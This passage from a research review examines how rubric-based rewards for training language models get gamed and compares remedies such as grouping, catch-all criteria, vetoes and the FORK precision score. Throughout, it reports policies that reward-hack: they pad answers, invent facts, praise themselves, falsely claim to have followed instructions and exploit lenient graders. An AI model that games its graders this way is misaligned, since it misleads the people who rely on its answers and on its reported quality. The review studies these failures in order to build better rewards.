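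The rule can also penalise good answers heavily. Suppose we put all four criteria in the fever example into one group. Answer A, the short and safe one, fails because it doesn't mention fluids, and its reward drops from 0.83 to 0. Answer B, with the made-up dose and the eight surplus paragraphs, still gets 1.00 because no criterion covers those faults. Grouping has therefore widened the worse answer's lead.

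### Weights, penalties and imitation

If some criteria have the wrong weights, correcting the weights should help even if the criteria are still added up the same way. The researchers tripled the weight of the critical criteria (13.5% of the total), set formatting and duplicate criteria to zero, and gave criteria that ask for needless tests a weight of −1. The held-out score was 25.3, no better than before. This doesn't settle whether the rebalancing that Mahmoud and colleagues proposed would help, because the new weights were based on importance and didn't treat absence-based criteria differently.

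When Gunjal and colleagues removed every "pitfall" criterion (a penalty for a mistake) from their model-written rubrics and trained again, the HealthBench score was still 37.2. They suspect the pitfalls were too vague to penalize anything, since writing a good one requires predicting the model's mistakes. Adding more penalties of the same kind may therefore achieve little, but the result is weaker evidence about the value of good penalties. HealthBench as a whole is also not very sensitive to the qualities that rubric training damages.

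As the section on length described, a stronger penalty for straying from the base model preserved the held-out score mostly by preventing the model from learning. At a moderate penalty, the policy trained on the weighted sum scored 27.9 on the held-out criteria and 27.7 on HealthBench. The policy trained on ProRubric scored 48.0 and 30.5, so it kept most of the base model's quality and gained 3.9 points on HealthBench. The researchers say that, after seeing the results, they chose to emphasise the range in which the policy still learns. They had predicted that ProRubric would lead by at least 5 points at the strongest setting, but it led by 4.3.

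Finally, they trained the model to imitate example answers from RubricHub instead of rewarding the model's own answers. Each example was the answer with the highest rubric score out of six. The held-out score rose to 66.3, compared with 54.1 for the base model, while the HealthBench score matched ProRubric's. The researchers conclude that the data does harm only when it is used as an additive reward. But a model that copies an answer also copies qualities that no criterion mentions, such as sensible length and accuracy, so this result fits the missing-criteria explanation equally well. At 8 billion parameters, imitation lowered the model's score on the science test GPQA-Diamond by 12 points, while both kinds of rubric training raised it by about 7.

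### Medicine, science, dialogue and writing

The same researchers trained separate policies for four kinds of task, then had DeepSeek-V4-Pro check 200 answers for each kind against four general criteria. An answer should deal with the main request first, fit the user's situation, include only useful material, and distinguish supported claims from uncertain ones. The table's first two columns of numbers give the change from the base model. The other two show how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna preferred the base model's answers to those of the policy trained on the weighted sum, as a percentage of comparisons with a clear winner. Neither judge saw a rubric for these comparisons.

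| Task | Change, weighted sum | Change, ProRubric | Base model wins (DeepSeek) | Base model wins (GPT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The two judges reached almost opposite verdicts on the same science answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy in 262 of 300 pairs. Yet in its separate checks, at most 1% of those preferred answers avoided useless or repeated material, compared with 35–42% of the base model's answers. When choosing a winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro treated completeness as worth the extra length, and GPT-5.6-luna did not. The judges therefore disagree on whether rubric training made the science answers worse overall, and no human scientist has compared them.

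The science results also don't fit either explanation well. Unlike the others, the science rubrics contained negative weights, but the policy's answers still became less focused, so having some penalties was not enough to prevent this. Changing only the aggregation also helped little in science. Word-for-word grouping recovered 2.6 points in the one reported run, and the single overall mark recovered between 0.5 and 3.2 across three runs. ProRubric, which both rewrites and groups the criteria, recovered 7.5 on average. In dialogue, by contrast, word-for-word grouping did as well as ProRubric.

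The researchers think the wording matters more in science because a policy can't meet the science criteria just by naming things. It can still earn points for relevant material that nobody asked for. The science rubrics are also much shorter (7.5 criteria on average, against 27 to 32), and with only four kinds of task, the researchers could not separate the effect of the task from the effect of the rubric's form.

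Nobody has explained why writing improved. The researchers tested the idea that a writing policy weaves new material into the text while a medical policy adds it at the end, but inserting the same amount of material in either position changed the reward by similar amounts. ProRubric also does worse than the weighted sum when breadth is the goal. On ResearchQA, which scores how much of a research topic an answer covers, ProRubric scored 61.1 and the weighted sum scored 62.9.

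### How much of the loss does the sum explain?

Word-for-word grouping is good evidence that aggregation matters, since nothing else about the criteria changed. It doesn't show that aggregation is the main cause, because about two thirds of the loss remained. The researchers attribute the remainder to the sum that ProRubric still takes across its groups, which rewards extra material. Two of their own results count against this explanation. ProRubric with a single group has no sum left, and neither does the single overall mark, at least formally, yet both ended within 0.1 points of ordinary ProRubric, more than 17 points below the base model.

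The single group is an imperfect test because in about two thirds of the training groups all the answers received the same reward, so the policy had nothing to learn from them. A grader that gives one overall mark may also add up the criteria in its reasoning. Still, if adding up the criteria were the whole problem, removing that step should have recovered more than 38% of the loss.

The test also favours the missing-criteria explanation, because the researchers measured the damage with physicians' criteria that the training rubrics did not contain. If the training rubric had included the physicians' requirement not to bury the advice to seek care, with enough weight, a weighted sum would have penalized the very long answer to "My baby has a fever". So the failure required both a reward that rose with each addition and a rubric that did not penalize the harm the additions did.

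Grouping can also supply missing criteria by accident. A grader that gives one overall mark can mark down padding or a false statement that no criterion mentions. ProRubric's paragraphs add requirements because the model that writes them is instructed to state what would make an answer fail, but these additions are limited. For the car accident, six of the ten failure conditions concern something the answer leaves out, such as a scan or a closing summary. The others include a definitive diagnosis and unexplained jargon, but none covers an invented dose or padding.

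The most direct comparison comes from a side experiment that added one general criterion to each rubric, requiring that the answer address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. With the weighted sum, this raised the held-out score from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as word-for-word grouping had. With ProRubric, it raised the score from 36.8 to 43.1. The combined gain of 17.1 points is close to the 19.0 that separate effects would give, which suggests that the two remedies fix different faults. The researchers point out that the added criterion closely matches what the physicians' criteria check, so its gain probably overstates what a rubric writer would achieve without knowing the test.

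Grader errors may account for part of what remains. Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training grader, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both checked the base model's answers against the physicians' positive criteria. In 27.5% of all checks, Doubao-lite judged the criterion met and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not. After training on the weighted sum, the figure rose to 44–46%. The policy had apparently learned to write answers that satisfy a lenient grader, and neither a longer rubric nor a different way of adding up the criteria would correct that.

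### Credit that depends on another criterion

Grouping treats every criterion in a group as equally necessary, which is often wrong. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses a narrower problem, in which one criterion deserves credit only if another holds, a condition that a weighted sum ignores. For example, an answer shouldn't earn much for supporting its advice with evidence if the advice is wrong. Similarly, a penalty for omitting a medical disclaimer makes sense only if the answer gives medical advice.

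Their method, GEAR, has a language model map the dependencies in each rubric before training. If criterion $i$ depends on a set of other criteria, its adjusted score is

$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_j \left(\hat q_j + (1-\hat q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the grader's confidence that the answer meets the criterion, $\hat q_j$ is the adjusted score of each criterion it depends on, and $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit that survives if that condition fails. The share is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 where the criterion doesn't apply at all without the condition. Suppose that a criterion worth 5 points asks for evidence, and correct advice is a strong prerequisite. If the grader is 90% confident that the evidence is there but only 10% confident that the advice is correct, the adjusted score is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25. The answer earns about 1.3 points,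 compared with 4.5 under a weighted sum.

Lv and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and tested them on rubric benchmarks for medicine, writing and law. The table shows the average results across the benchmarks.

| Aggregation | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| All-or-nothing dependencies | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Weighted sum, conditions written into the criteria | 69.9 | 70.4 |
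| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Just writing the conditions into the criteria recovered about half of GEAR's gain, so here too the wording of a rubric and its aggregation overlap. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people preferred GEAR's in 72.9% of the pairs that weren't ties. But they judged how well the answers fitted the rubric, not factual correctness, and the benchmarks are also rubrics. Lv and colleagues didn't test the qualities that rubrics leave out, and they say that GEAR can't recover an omitted criterion.

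All-or-nothing dependencies did worse than the plain sum, but all-or-nothing groups did better. This may be because Lv and colleagues used a small grader, Qwen3-8B, and let its verdict on one criterion cancel the credit for others. A grader that is right 92% of the time on each criterion has only about a 51% chance of getting eight in a row right. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the grader gave one verdict for the entire group, so errors on separate criteria didn't compound in the same way.

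Other developers reserve strict rules for a few criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets the reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. The resulting model, which answers questions about images, scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher across 15 benchmarks than one trained only on checks of the final answer. That gain also reflects changes in how the criteria are checked and scaled, so we can't tell how much the strict rule contributed.

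*CARE* (2026) describes a veto for criteria that target reward hacking. An answer that violates any of them gets zero, regardless of its other points. A similar veto on made-up doses would put answer A ahead of answer B, but someone would have to write that criterion first.

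## Do general catch-all criteria catch what the specific ones miss?

Catch-all criteria catch only part of what the specific ones miss. A catch-all criterion is a general requirement, such as "no false or unnecessary content", that developers add to every rubric. Catch-alls seem to work against conspicuous tricks, such as answers that praise themselves, but they do much less against padding and false claims. In the experiment that tested them most directly, they recovered about 30% of the overall quality lost through rubric training.

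General criteria are attractive because nobody has to foresee the specific fault. In the fever example, the grader read answer B's made-up dose but had no criterion for recording the error. A criterion such as "every claim is correct" would let it do so. Suppose the paediatrician adds that criterion and another against needless content, each worth 5 points. Answer A meets both and scores 25 out of 28. Answer B fails both and stays at 18, so answer A now leads by 0.89 to 0.64.

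### General criteria that began as specific complaints

Developers have mostly written catch-alls after seeing a model misbehave. *SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) used a reward model that scores answers according to written principles. The model being trained began to praise itself, which distorted the scores, and to over-explain, for example by adding similar worked examples after solving a maths problem. Instead of collecting new human comparisons of the updated model's answers, the usual remedy, the researchers wrote one extra principle by hand for each problem and gave it to the reward model.

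*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* credits that work for its remedy. In early experiments, models trained on checklists sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself, so the researchers added one "universal requirement" to all 130,000 checklists. The response must address the request directly, without off-topic material, and in a tone that suits the context. This requirement has a weight of 100, the maximum.

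The resulting model improved on all five benchmarks. On AlpacaEval, its win rate rose from 36.2% to 37.1% after a correction for length, so there is no sign that it learned to pad its answers. But the reported comparisons all used checklists that included the requirement, so they don't show how much it contributed to the improvement.

Two features of this set-up probably helped the requirement work. The grader gave each criterion a score from 0 to 100, averaged over 25 attempts, so a slightly padded answer could score higher than a badly padded one. The training also used pairs of answers that the base model had written in advance, so the policy could not keep adjusting its answers to the checklist, which it can do in GRPO.

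The self-praise that Rezaei and colleagues cite comes from *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, from the Chinese company Ant Group and Zhejiang University, trained a 30-billion-parameter model on more than 10,000 rubrics. They reviewed early training answers with suspiciously high rewards, sorted the tricks they found, and wrote a separate check for two of them: compliments on the user's question and praise of the answer itself.

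The check is very specific. The grader isolates the first sentence and decides whether it praises the question. "This is a great question" counts, but "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field" doesn't, because it praises the field, not the question. The grader then searches the whole text for remarks on the answer's own quality, including notes at the end and phrases in bold. An answer that fails gets a reward of zero.

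He, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a similar problem in *AdvancedIF*, from training Llama 4 Maverick at Meta to follow complicated instructions. The policy added remarks such as "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!", and the grader accepted these claims. Training the grader on human verdicts helped. As a further safeguard, the researchers added two criteria to every rubric. The first requires a clean response without "weird artifacts" such as long self-evaluations, and the second requires the last sentence to be complete.

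The evidence that these checks worked is limited. Huang and colleagues report that training became more stable and could run for longer, but give no figures for the check alone. When He and colleagues removed their two criteria, the policy went back to producing artifacts and overlong answers. They call the problem fully solved, but they judged this by reading examples and give no counts.

*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) reports how common such text becomes. Liu and Wang trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a reward model that reads two answers and picks the better one, then tested it on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as word limits. The trained model explicitly claimed to have followed the instructions in 56 answers, compared with 1 for the base model. Its average score on the test fell from 77.0 to 73.8.

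Liu and Wang's own reward doesn't need a criterion against claims of compliance, because their grader can run a short program to count the words, and such claims don't change the count. Their policies claimed compliance in at most 2 answers. This works only for requirements that a program can check, so it wouldn't work for "gives safe advice".

Rezaei and colleagues argue that generic criteria struggle to catch subtle errors, and give self-praise as an example. It seems a poor one, because self-praise looks much the same in every answer, a grader can find it by locating one sentence, and a policy can stop doing it without losing any useful content. A made-up dose has none of these properties. It looks like the rest of the advice, and the grader has to know the right dose to notice it.

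### Adding two criteria to every rubric

Ryu and colleagues (October 2026) ran the most direct test of broad catch-alls. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct once on rubrics from RubricHub and once with two criteria added to every rubric. The added criteria were necessity ("every part is needed", with nothing repeated, padded or tangential) and factual correctness ("every claim is correct and supported"). GPT-5.4 then compared each trained model's answers with the base model's without seeing the rubric, using the judge prompt from Mahmoud and colleagues.

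The table shows how often GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model. The last column reports a separate experiment, discussed below, that raised the weight of the absence-based criteria already in the rubrics.

| Test questions | Plain rubric reward | With two catch-alls | With heavier absence-based criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricHub, medical | 3.1% | 4.3% | 8.5% |
| HealthBench | 7.1% | 18.5% | 6.3% |
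| RubricHub, science | 38.6% | 42.5% | not tested |
| ResearchQA | 16.1% | 26.6% | not tested |

The catch-alls helped on all four sets, but the base model still won most comparisons on every one. The 1.2-point improvement on the medical questions may be due to chance. The gains were larger on HealthBench and ResearchQA, whose questions were not used in training.

A win rate makes the remedy look weaker than it is, because an answer that is somewhat less bad than before still loses. GPT-5.4's ratings of the medical answers, on a scale from 1 to 7, give a fuller picture:

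| Quality | Base model | Plain rubric reward | With two catch-alls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.83 | 5.34 | 5.64 |
| Factual correctness | 4.90 | 3.77 | 3.76 |
| Conciseness | 5.58 | 1.14 | 1.85 |
| Relevance | 5.95 | 4.05 | 4.57 |
| Safety | 5.46 | 4.98 | 5.11 |
| Overall | 4.94 | 3.29 | 3.79 |

The plain rubric reward lowered the overall rating by 1.65 points, and the catch-all criteria recovered 0.50 of those points, or 30%. Completeness was the only rating that ended above the base model's.

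Factual correctness didn't improve, although one of the two catch-all criteria covered only that. Relevance and conciseness improved a little. Answers became 8% shorter, but at about 8,500 characters they were still much longer than the base model's 2,400. The catch-alls didn't help with the faults that the rubrics already named, either. The base model's answers met 40.4% of the absence-based criteria, compared with 37.2% after plain rubric training and 34.0% with the catch-alls.

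### Why one verdict on a long answer changes so little

Part of the reason is dilution. The expert rubrics that Rezaei and colleagues used have 18 criteria on average. If all criteria have equal weight, two added catch-all criteria account for 10% of the reward. An answer that fails both but meets three more of the other criteria still scores 5 points higher. Gains of that size are realistic, since plain rubric training in the experiment by Ryu and colleagues raised the share of presence-based criteria met by 15 percentage points, which would be 2.7 criteria out of 18.

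Giving the catch-alls more weight would reduce the dilution, but a yes-or-no verdict on a whole answer has a deeper problem. In the simple model from the section on theory, each statement has a 5% chance of meeting any given criterion and a 5% chance of being false. An answer with $n$ statements is free of false claims with probability $0.95^n$. If a criterion that requires every claim to be correct holds a share $c$ of the reward, the expected score is

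$$(1-c)(1-0.95^n) + c \cdot 0.95^n = (1-c) - (1-2c)\,0.95^n$$

The table compares this score, for a share of 10%, with the score without the catch-all.

| Statements | Chance that every claim is correct | Score without the catch-all | Score with the catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 36% | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 45 | 10% | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The catch-all lowers the score of long answers, but longer answers still score higher. The formula implies that this is true whenever the catch-all's share of the weight is below one half. At exactly one half, length makes no difference, and above one half an empty answer scores best. No weight leads the policy to stop at a sensible length. Deducting 0.1 for each false claim does, and in the earlier table it put the best length at 45 statements. This deduction grows with every error, whereas an answer can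 fail the catch-all only once, so under the catch-all, false claims after the first don't lower the score further.

This result depends on a statement being as likely to meet a given criterion as to be false. If the chances are instead 10% and 5%, and the catch-all is worth 10% of the score, the expected score peaks at about 54 statements. An answer of that length contains 2.7 false statements on average and fails the catch-all 94% of the time.

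GRPO makes the problem worse because it uses only the differences in reward within a group of answers. Once the policy writes 100 statements per answer, no answer passes in about 91% of groups of 16, and in those groups the criterion doesn't affect the ranking. The catch-all therefore has the most influence early in training, when answers are short, and loses influence as they grow. A lenient grader that passes every answer also keeps the criterion from affecting the ranking.

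The grader also has to be able to answer the question. When Ryu and colleagues chose their training grader, they compared its judgements on 40 answers with the majority view of three frontier models. The correlation was 0.72 for whether an answer meets a criterion and 0.70 for whether a statement is correct, but only 0.53 for whether a statement is necessary. The correctness and necessity judgements concerned one statement at a time, and deciding whether every part of a 9,000-character answer is needed is presumably harder. Asking whether each sentence is correct and necessary gives a score that can distinguish one error from ten, and Ryu and colleagues built their reward that way.

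### Raising the weight of existing penalties

Mahmoud and colleagues suggested changing the weights of different types of criteria as a next step, and Ryu and colleagues tried it. They had a language model pick out the absence-based criteria in each rubric and raise their weights, then trained as before.

The win rate on RubricHub's medical questions rose from 3.1% to 8.5%, but on HealthBench it fell from 7.1% to 6.3%. Answers stayed as long as before, and the share of statements that were necessary and correct fell from 25.5% to 24.2%. The method showed no consistent benefit in these results.

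A heavier penalty covers only the faults someone listed. For example, tripling the weight of a criterion against aspirin does not penalize a made-up dose of another medicine. Absence-based criteria also hold only 8.6% of the weight in RubricHub, so they would need more than ten times their current weight to make up half of the reward.

The sorting rule probably weakened the test too. Ryu and colleagues counted a criterion as absence-based even if it combined something to include with something to avoid. Raising the weight of "explains the treatment options without recommending one", for example, also raises the reward for explaining the options. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what carefully chosen penalties could achieve, and researchers writing such penalties would still have to foresee the failures.

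### Vetoes

An answer can make up for failing a weighted criterion by doing well on others, but a veto cancels the whole reward. Huang and colleagues use a veto for self-praise. The reward used by He and colleagues is 1 if the answer meets every criterion and 0 otherwise, so every criterion acts as a veto, including the two they added.

He and colleagues compared this rule with a reward equal to the share of criteria met. On their benchmark, Llama 4 Maverick scored 51.4 before training, 53.6 after training on the share of criteria, and 58.1 after training on the all-or-nothing reward. The benchmark counts only answers that meet every criterion, which favours the all-or-nothing reward. They also report an average of 55.7 for an equal mixture of the two rewards, but the three scores behind that average have a mean of 52.8. If those scores are right, the mixture did worse than either reward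 alone.

Other developers use less drastic versions. Yu and colleagues handle a few critical violations, such as repetitive text or an answer in the wrong language, separately from the rest of the rubric. Liu and Wang divide their criteria into hard rules, which an answer meets or doesn't, and principles, which the grader scores from 0 to 100. The reward is the number of hard rules met plus a fraction, always below 1, for the principles. An answer that breaks more hard rules therefore always ranks lower, however well written it is, but it still gets credit for the rules it meets.

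A veto on made-up doses would rule out answer B, but a veto on *any* false claim would be far too strict. In the simple model, and assuming that whether a statement is false has no bearing on whether it meets a criterion, the expected score becomes

$$0.95^n\,(1-0.95^n)$$

The expected score is highest at 13 or 14 statements, where the answer covers about half of the rubric and scores zero half of the time. An answer with 45 statements covers 90% of the rubric but has an expected score of only 0.09. Unlike the weighted catch-all, the veto stops answers from growing without limit, but it does so by discouraging thorough answers.

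Vetoes therefore suit faults that a good answer never contains and that a grader rarely flags by mistake. If a rubric has ten vetoes and the grader wrongly applies each of them to 2% of sound answers, 18% of those answers get no reward. The near-miss examples in the check by Huang and colleagues, such as praise for a field rather than for the question, are meant to prevent such mistakes.

A narrow check is also easier to evade. Huang and colleagues check only the first sentence for praise of the question, so a policy could learn to put the praise in the second.

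### Bringing back the overall judgement

Catch-alls may still be worth adding because one sentence serves every prompt and no expert has to write it. In the experiments by Ryu and colleagues, the catch-alls barely reduced what the answers covered. The rubric score rose slightly on three of the four sets of questions and fell from 64.4% to 62.1% on ResearchQA. Catch-alls also suit absolute prohibitions that apply to every medical prompt, such as never inventing a study, which experts would otherwise have to repeat in thousands of rubrics.

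General criteria work best in short rubrics, where they make up a larger share of the reward. In the fever example, the two added criteria carry 36% of the points, which is enough to reverse the ranking. But as their share grows, the reward depends less on the expert's list and more on the grader's opinion of the whole answer, which the rubric was meant to replace.

Ryu and colleagues also tested the extreme case, in which the grader's preference is the entire reward. The grader compared each new answer with one from the base model and picked the better of the two, based on coverage of the rubric, necessity and factual correctness. The catch-alls cover the last two of these qualities. The trained model beat the base model on 65.4% of the medical questions and 71.6% of the HealthBench questions, compared with 4.3% and 18.5% for the model trained with the catch-alls. The grader could evidently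 detect padding and inaccuracy when it compared two answers, but two yes-or-no verdicts among dozens passed little of that information to the policy.

But on the medical questions, training on overall preference improved coverage only about a third as much as plain rubric training did. The model met 27.5% of the weighted criteria, compared with 22.6% for the base model and 35.7% after plain rubric training. Its high win rate is also partly due to the test, because GPT-5.4 judged the answers by much the same standard that the grader had applied in training. Among the grading tasks that Ryu and colleagues checked, their grader agreed best with the frontier models when choosing between two answers (0.85), but the models could agree because they share the same preferences.

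Liu and Wang's results show how such tastes can mislead. The policy that learned to claim compliance also gained 9.1 points on Arena-Hard, a test of general usefulness in which a model picks the better answer. The gain shrank to 2.5 points when the test corrected for style. A reward that relies on an overall impression can teach a policy to make a good impression, even while it follows instructions less well.

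Another of Liu and Wang's experiments suggests that general criteria are less reliable than specific ones even when a model writes both. They trained a small model to write rubrics, rewarding it when its rubric ranked the answer people preferred above the other. The model began to write fewer hard rules and more principles, many of which named generic qualities such as accuracy. It dropped some of the explicit requirements that experts had listed, such as writing entirely in Spanish. Ties between answers became rarer, because principles are scored from 0 to 100 and can separate answers that a yes-or-no rule leaves tied. But when a principle decided between two answers, the choice matched people's preference less often than when a hard rule did.

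## Can a reward check every statement instead of only the listed points?

A reward can check every statement in an answer. In the experiment that compared the three approaches, checking every statement did far better than catch-all criteria or heavier penalties. The hard part is deciding which statements an answer needs. The most successful method uses the rubric to decide, so it can also penalize good advice that the rubric's author forgot to list.

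The usual rubric score measures only recall, so it needs to be paired with precision, the share of an answer's content that is both wanted and true. To score precision in the fever example, a grader would check whether each sentence in answer B's eight surplus paragraphs is true and whether the answer needs it.

### Rewarding truth alone

The simplest precision reward is the share of an answer's claims that are true. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that a model trained on this reward learns to write much shorter answers, because it is easier to get one fact right than fifty. If the reward also counts the number of true facts, the model can raise its score by adding true facts that don't answer the question. In an early experiment, the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had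 few details about his work, and then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law.

Their final reward therefore has a third part, which asks a language model whether the answer is better than a reference answer. The researchers, most of them at Meta, report that the share of true claims rose by 23.1 percentage points on average and the number of true facts rose by 23%.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce this method and four others, and found almost no significant improvement over the untrained model on a common set of tests. They gave the Meta method only a tenth of its original training, so their result doesn't refute the original one. But 36% of the biographies their version wrote contained true claims that were irrelevant to the question. Excluding irrelevant claims lowered measured precision by 4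 to 15 points across all the methods that gave long answers.

In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with a truth reward alone, a rubric reward alone and a mixture. The truth reward was 1 if the answer contained no unsupported sentence and 0 otherwise. The mixture gave 50% of its weight to truth, 40% to the rubric and 10% to a comparison with the base model's answer.

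| Reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Rubric score | Factual sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 |
| Truth only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 |
| Rubric only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 |
| Mixture | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 |

Each reward alone improved the quality it measured and worsened the other. The mixture improved both modestly, and the pattern was the same with an 8-billion-parameter model. A truth reward of 1 or 0 for the whole answer has the same weakness as a catch-all criterion, because false sentences after the first don't lower the score any further.

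### How FORK scores an answer

Ryu and colleagues call their reward FORK. It combines the rubric score with a precision score in which every sentence has to be both true and necessary. Their candidate graders were poor at judging necessity when asked directly, so FORK approaches the question through the rubric:

1. A language model splits the answer into units of about one sentence. It keeps the original wording and drops greetings, headings and linking phrases.
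2. For each criterion that the answer meets, the grader lists the units that help to meet it. Every criterion has one point of credit, which these units share equally. A unit that helps with several criteria adds up its shares.
3. The grader reads the answer with the credits beside each unit and chooses the lowest credit that makes a unit necessary. It can choose a low threshold if the question calls for a long list. It also strikes out units that only repeat an earlier one.
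4. The grader separately decides whether each unit is true. It can answer "uncertain" if it can't confirm a claim, and a word like "may" doesn't excuse a doubtful one.
5. Precision is the share of units that are both necessary and true.

The reward is then a weighted harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$, known as an F-score:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

At $\beta = 1$ the two count equally, and a higher $\beta$ gives recall more weight.

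Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria and a ten-sentence answer meets six of them. Its recall is 0.6. The grader sets the threshold at 0.3.

| Sentences | What they contribute | Credit each | Count towards precision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | One criterion each | 1.00 | Yes |
| 3 | Two criteria | 2.00 | Yes |
| 4 | One criterion, but the statement is false | 1.00 | No |
| 5 | One criterion, shared with 6 and 7 | 0.33 | Yes |
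| 6 and 7 | The same point as sentence 5 | 0.33 | No |
| 8 to 10 | No criterion | 0 | No |

Four of the ten sentences count, so precision is 0.4 and the F-score is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / (0.4 + 0.6) = 0.48. A second answer has five sentences, four of which count, and meets five criteria, so its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5, and its F-score is 0.62. The first answer would score higher on the plain rubric, 0.6 to 0.5, but the second scores higher under FORK.

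The harmonic mean matters because a simple average would let a high score on one measure make up for a low score on the other. A single true sentence that meets one of the ten criteria has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1. Its average is 0.55 and its F-score is 0.18, so the average would rank it above the ten-sentence answer, which scores 0.50. When Ryu and colleagues trained on the average, recall reached 26.2%, compared with 32.5% when they trained on the F-score.

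### Results against the base model

The set-up was the same as in the test of catch-all criteria, where GPT-5.4 compared the answers without seeing the rubric. To measure precision, however, GPT-5.4 was shown the rubric and judged directly whether each sentence was correct and necessary. The table shows the results on RubricHub's medical questions.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Wins against base model | Length (characters) |
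|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | | 2,432 |
| Plain rubric score | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| Direct questions about each sentence | 33.8% | 47.7% | 44.0% | 4,312 |
| FORK ($\beta = 1$) | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

FORK kept about three quarters of the recall that the plain rubric score had gained, with answers less than half as long. The 68.0% win rate was at $\beta = 1$, where recall was 3.2 points lower than with the plain rubric score. At $\beta = 1.25$, recall matched the plain rubric score (35.8%), precision was 49.0%, and answers were around 4,400 characters long. Raising $\beta$ to 2 made both recall and precision worse, and Ryu and colleagues don't explain why.

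The fourth row shows how much the shared credit contributes. In that version, the grader saw the rubric and answered two questions about each sentence: whether it was correct and whether a concise answer would have included it. This alone halved answer length and raised the win rate from 3.1% to 44.0%, so most of the improvement comes from checking sentences one at a time. Some of FORK's lead over this version may also reflect the judge's bias toward short answers, because the two performed equally well under the second judge prompt that Ryu and colleagues tried.

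A model might get around such a reward by writing long sentences, since a sentence that makes five points still counts as one unit. In a related test, when the researchers split answers at line breaks instead of sentences, the answers grew from 4,312 to 5,775 characters and the win rate fell to 37.8%, which suggests that the size of the unit matters.

FORK also did well on questions outside its training set. On HealthBench, it beat the base model in 74.1% of comparisons, against 7.1% for the plain rubric score, with almost the same recall. On ResearchQA, it won 67.1% of comparisons, against 16.1% for the plain rubric score, but its recall was 5.5 points lower.

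Despite the truth check, the model didn't become more accurate than it was before training. GPT-5.4 rated its factual correctness at 4.81 out of 7, against 4.90 for the base model and 3.77 after plain rubric training. Since its answers were 45% longer than the base model's, the error rate per sentence probably fell a little. Completeness rose from 4.83 to 5.73 and safety from 5.46 to 6.06, although no part of the reward measured safety directly. At $\beta = 1.25$, the trained model also met 42.9% of the absence-based criteria, up from 40.4% for the base model, whereas plain rubric training and the catch-alls had both lowered that share.

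### Overall preference as the reward

Rewarding overall preference is much simpler than FORK and won almost as many comparisons. The policy earns 1 if the grader prefers its answer to the base model's, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The grader judges the answer as a whole, so it can give credit for a useful point that no criterion mentions.

Its weakness is that every win earns a reward of 1, however large the margin. Once the policy usually beats the base model, most of its answers earn the same reward, and the training algorithm has little to learn from. If the grader prefers the policy's answer 95% of the time, all 16 answers in a group win in about 44% of groups, and the policy learns nothing from those groups. This may be why recall rose by only 4.9 points. A stronger or regularly updated opponent might help, but Ryu and colleagues used the base model throughout.

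*ConRub-Med* (2026) takes its reward from the rubric and uses a judge's preferences between pairs of answers only when every answer in a group has the same score. A preference counts only if it stays the same when the order of the two answers is reversed.

### Useful points that no criterion mentions

FORK's grader instructions state that a sentence without rubric credit "is never necessary". So a sentence that addresses no criterion always lowers precision, whether it is padding, a dangerous error or good advice. The truth check can change the reward only for sentences that already have credit.

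Without its eight surplus paragraphs, answer B still beat answer A by 15 points under a length penalty. Suppose answer A has two sentences about urgent assessment and one that asks for the temperature. Its recall is 0.83 and its precision is 1, so it scores 0.91 at $\beta = 1$. The trimmed answer B has the same three sentences plus one about fluids and one with the made-up dose. Its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.8, so it scores 0.89, slightly behind answer A. At $\beta = 1.25$, answer B wins by 0.91 to 0.89.

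Deleting the made-up dose from answer B would raise its score to 1.00, so FORK discourages inventing a dose. But it would discourage a correct dose equally, because neither sentence earns credit. It also gives the same penalty to a dose that could harm the baby as to a harmless remark about the weather.

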